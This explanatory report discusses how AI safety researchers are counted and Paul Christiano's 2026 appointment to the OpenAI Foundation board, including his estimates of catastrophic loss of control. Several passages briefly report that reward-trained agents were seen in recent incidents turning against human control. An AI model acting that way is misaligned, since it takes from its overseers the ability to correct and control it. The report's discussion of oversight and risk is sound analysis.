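How alignment research is defined matters even more than how researchers are counted. Arb Research put the number of people who adjust models' behaviour after their main training at more than 500, "in some sense", nearly all of them at companies. Including them would nearly double the total number of technical researchers and mean that a large part of alignment research already happens inside companies. Whether to include them depends on whether teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is alignment research or ordinary product work.

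There is little evidence for 2026 beyond a newspaper columnist's comparison. In March, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg described spending on safety jobs as a rounding error next to spending on more powerful systems, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). The blog post also reports her conclusion that the industry's safety staff could fit on one flight, but does not explain how they were counted. It adds that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year.

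### Christiano on OpenAI's board

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board in September 2026. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board and joined the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University chairs. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

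In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

He worries that AI may soon be able to do all of AI research, perhaps within months, though it could take several years. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers. He thinks algorithms could improve more in the six months after that point than in the previous nine years or so. Developers meanwhile train their agents to maximize reward, and he sees the recent incidents as evidence that such training can turn agents against human control.

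He believes that reducing the risk enough will take national and international agreements, but he also thinks developers can do a lot on their own. They can slow down when necessary, share evidence about risks and work towards common standards. This is again an argument for working inside the companies, though he left OpenAI in 2021 and built his reputation outside it.

Christiano's three roles conflict in places. The Foundation's announcement says that in his government job he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He had spent much of his time in government evaluating frontier models, so this strict rule means the government loses his advice on the subject where he was probably most useful.

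The announcement sets no such terms for ARC. The conflict of interest there is smaller than it would be at METR, since ARC studies theory and doesn't evaluate OpenAI's products. But if the Foundation considered a grant to ARC, Christiano would need to stay out of the decision.

One reader of his statement agreed that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify, and wanted OpenAI to do more than add a trusted director. The reader proposed fixed conditions for stopping work, independent access to evidence and protection for staff who dissent. This seems right, because a director can learn what outsiders can't but may not be free to tell them, which leaves the public trusting one person's judgement again. Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's safety incidents when Christiano joined his committee.

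Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in the same week, saying that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Christiano, who was joining an AI company rather than leaving one, had said something similar about the whole industry. Coxon can now speak more freely, but he has given up whatever influence he had over what Anthropic does.

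Christiano's influence will be hard to see from outside. He had called for steps like OpenAI's agreement in November to admit outside evaluators, but the timing doesn't show that he had anything to do with it. Transluce's full report will go to a safety committee. If that is the committee Christiano joined, he will be able to read what OpenAI removes from the public version.
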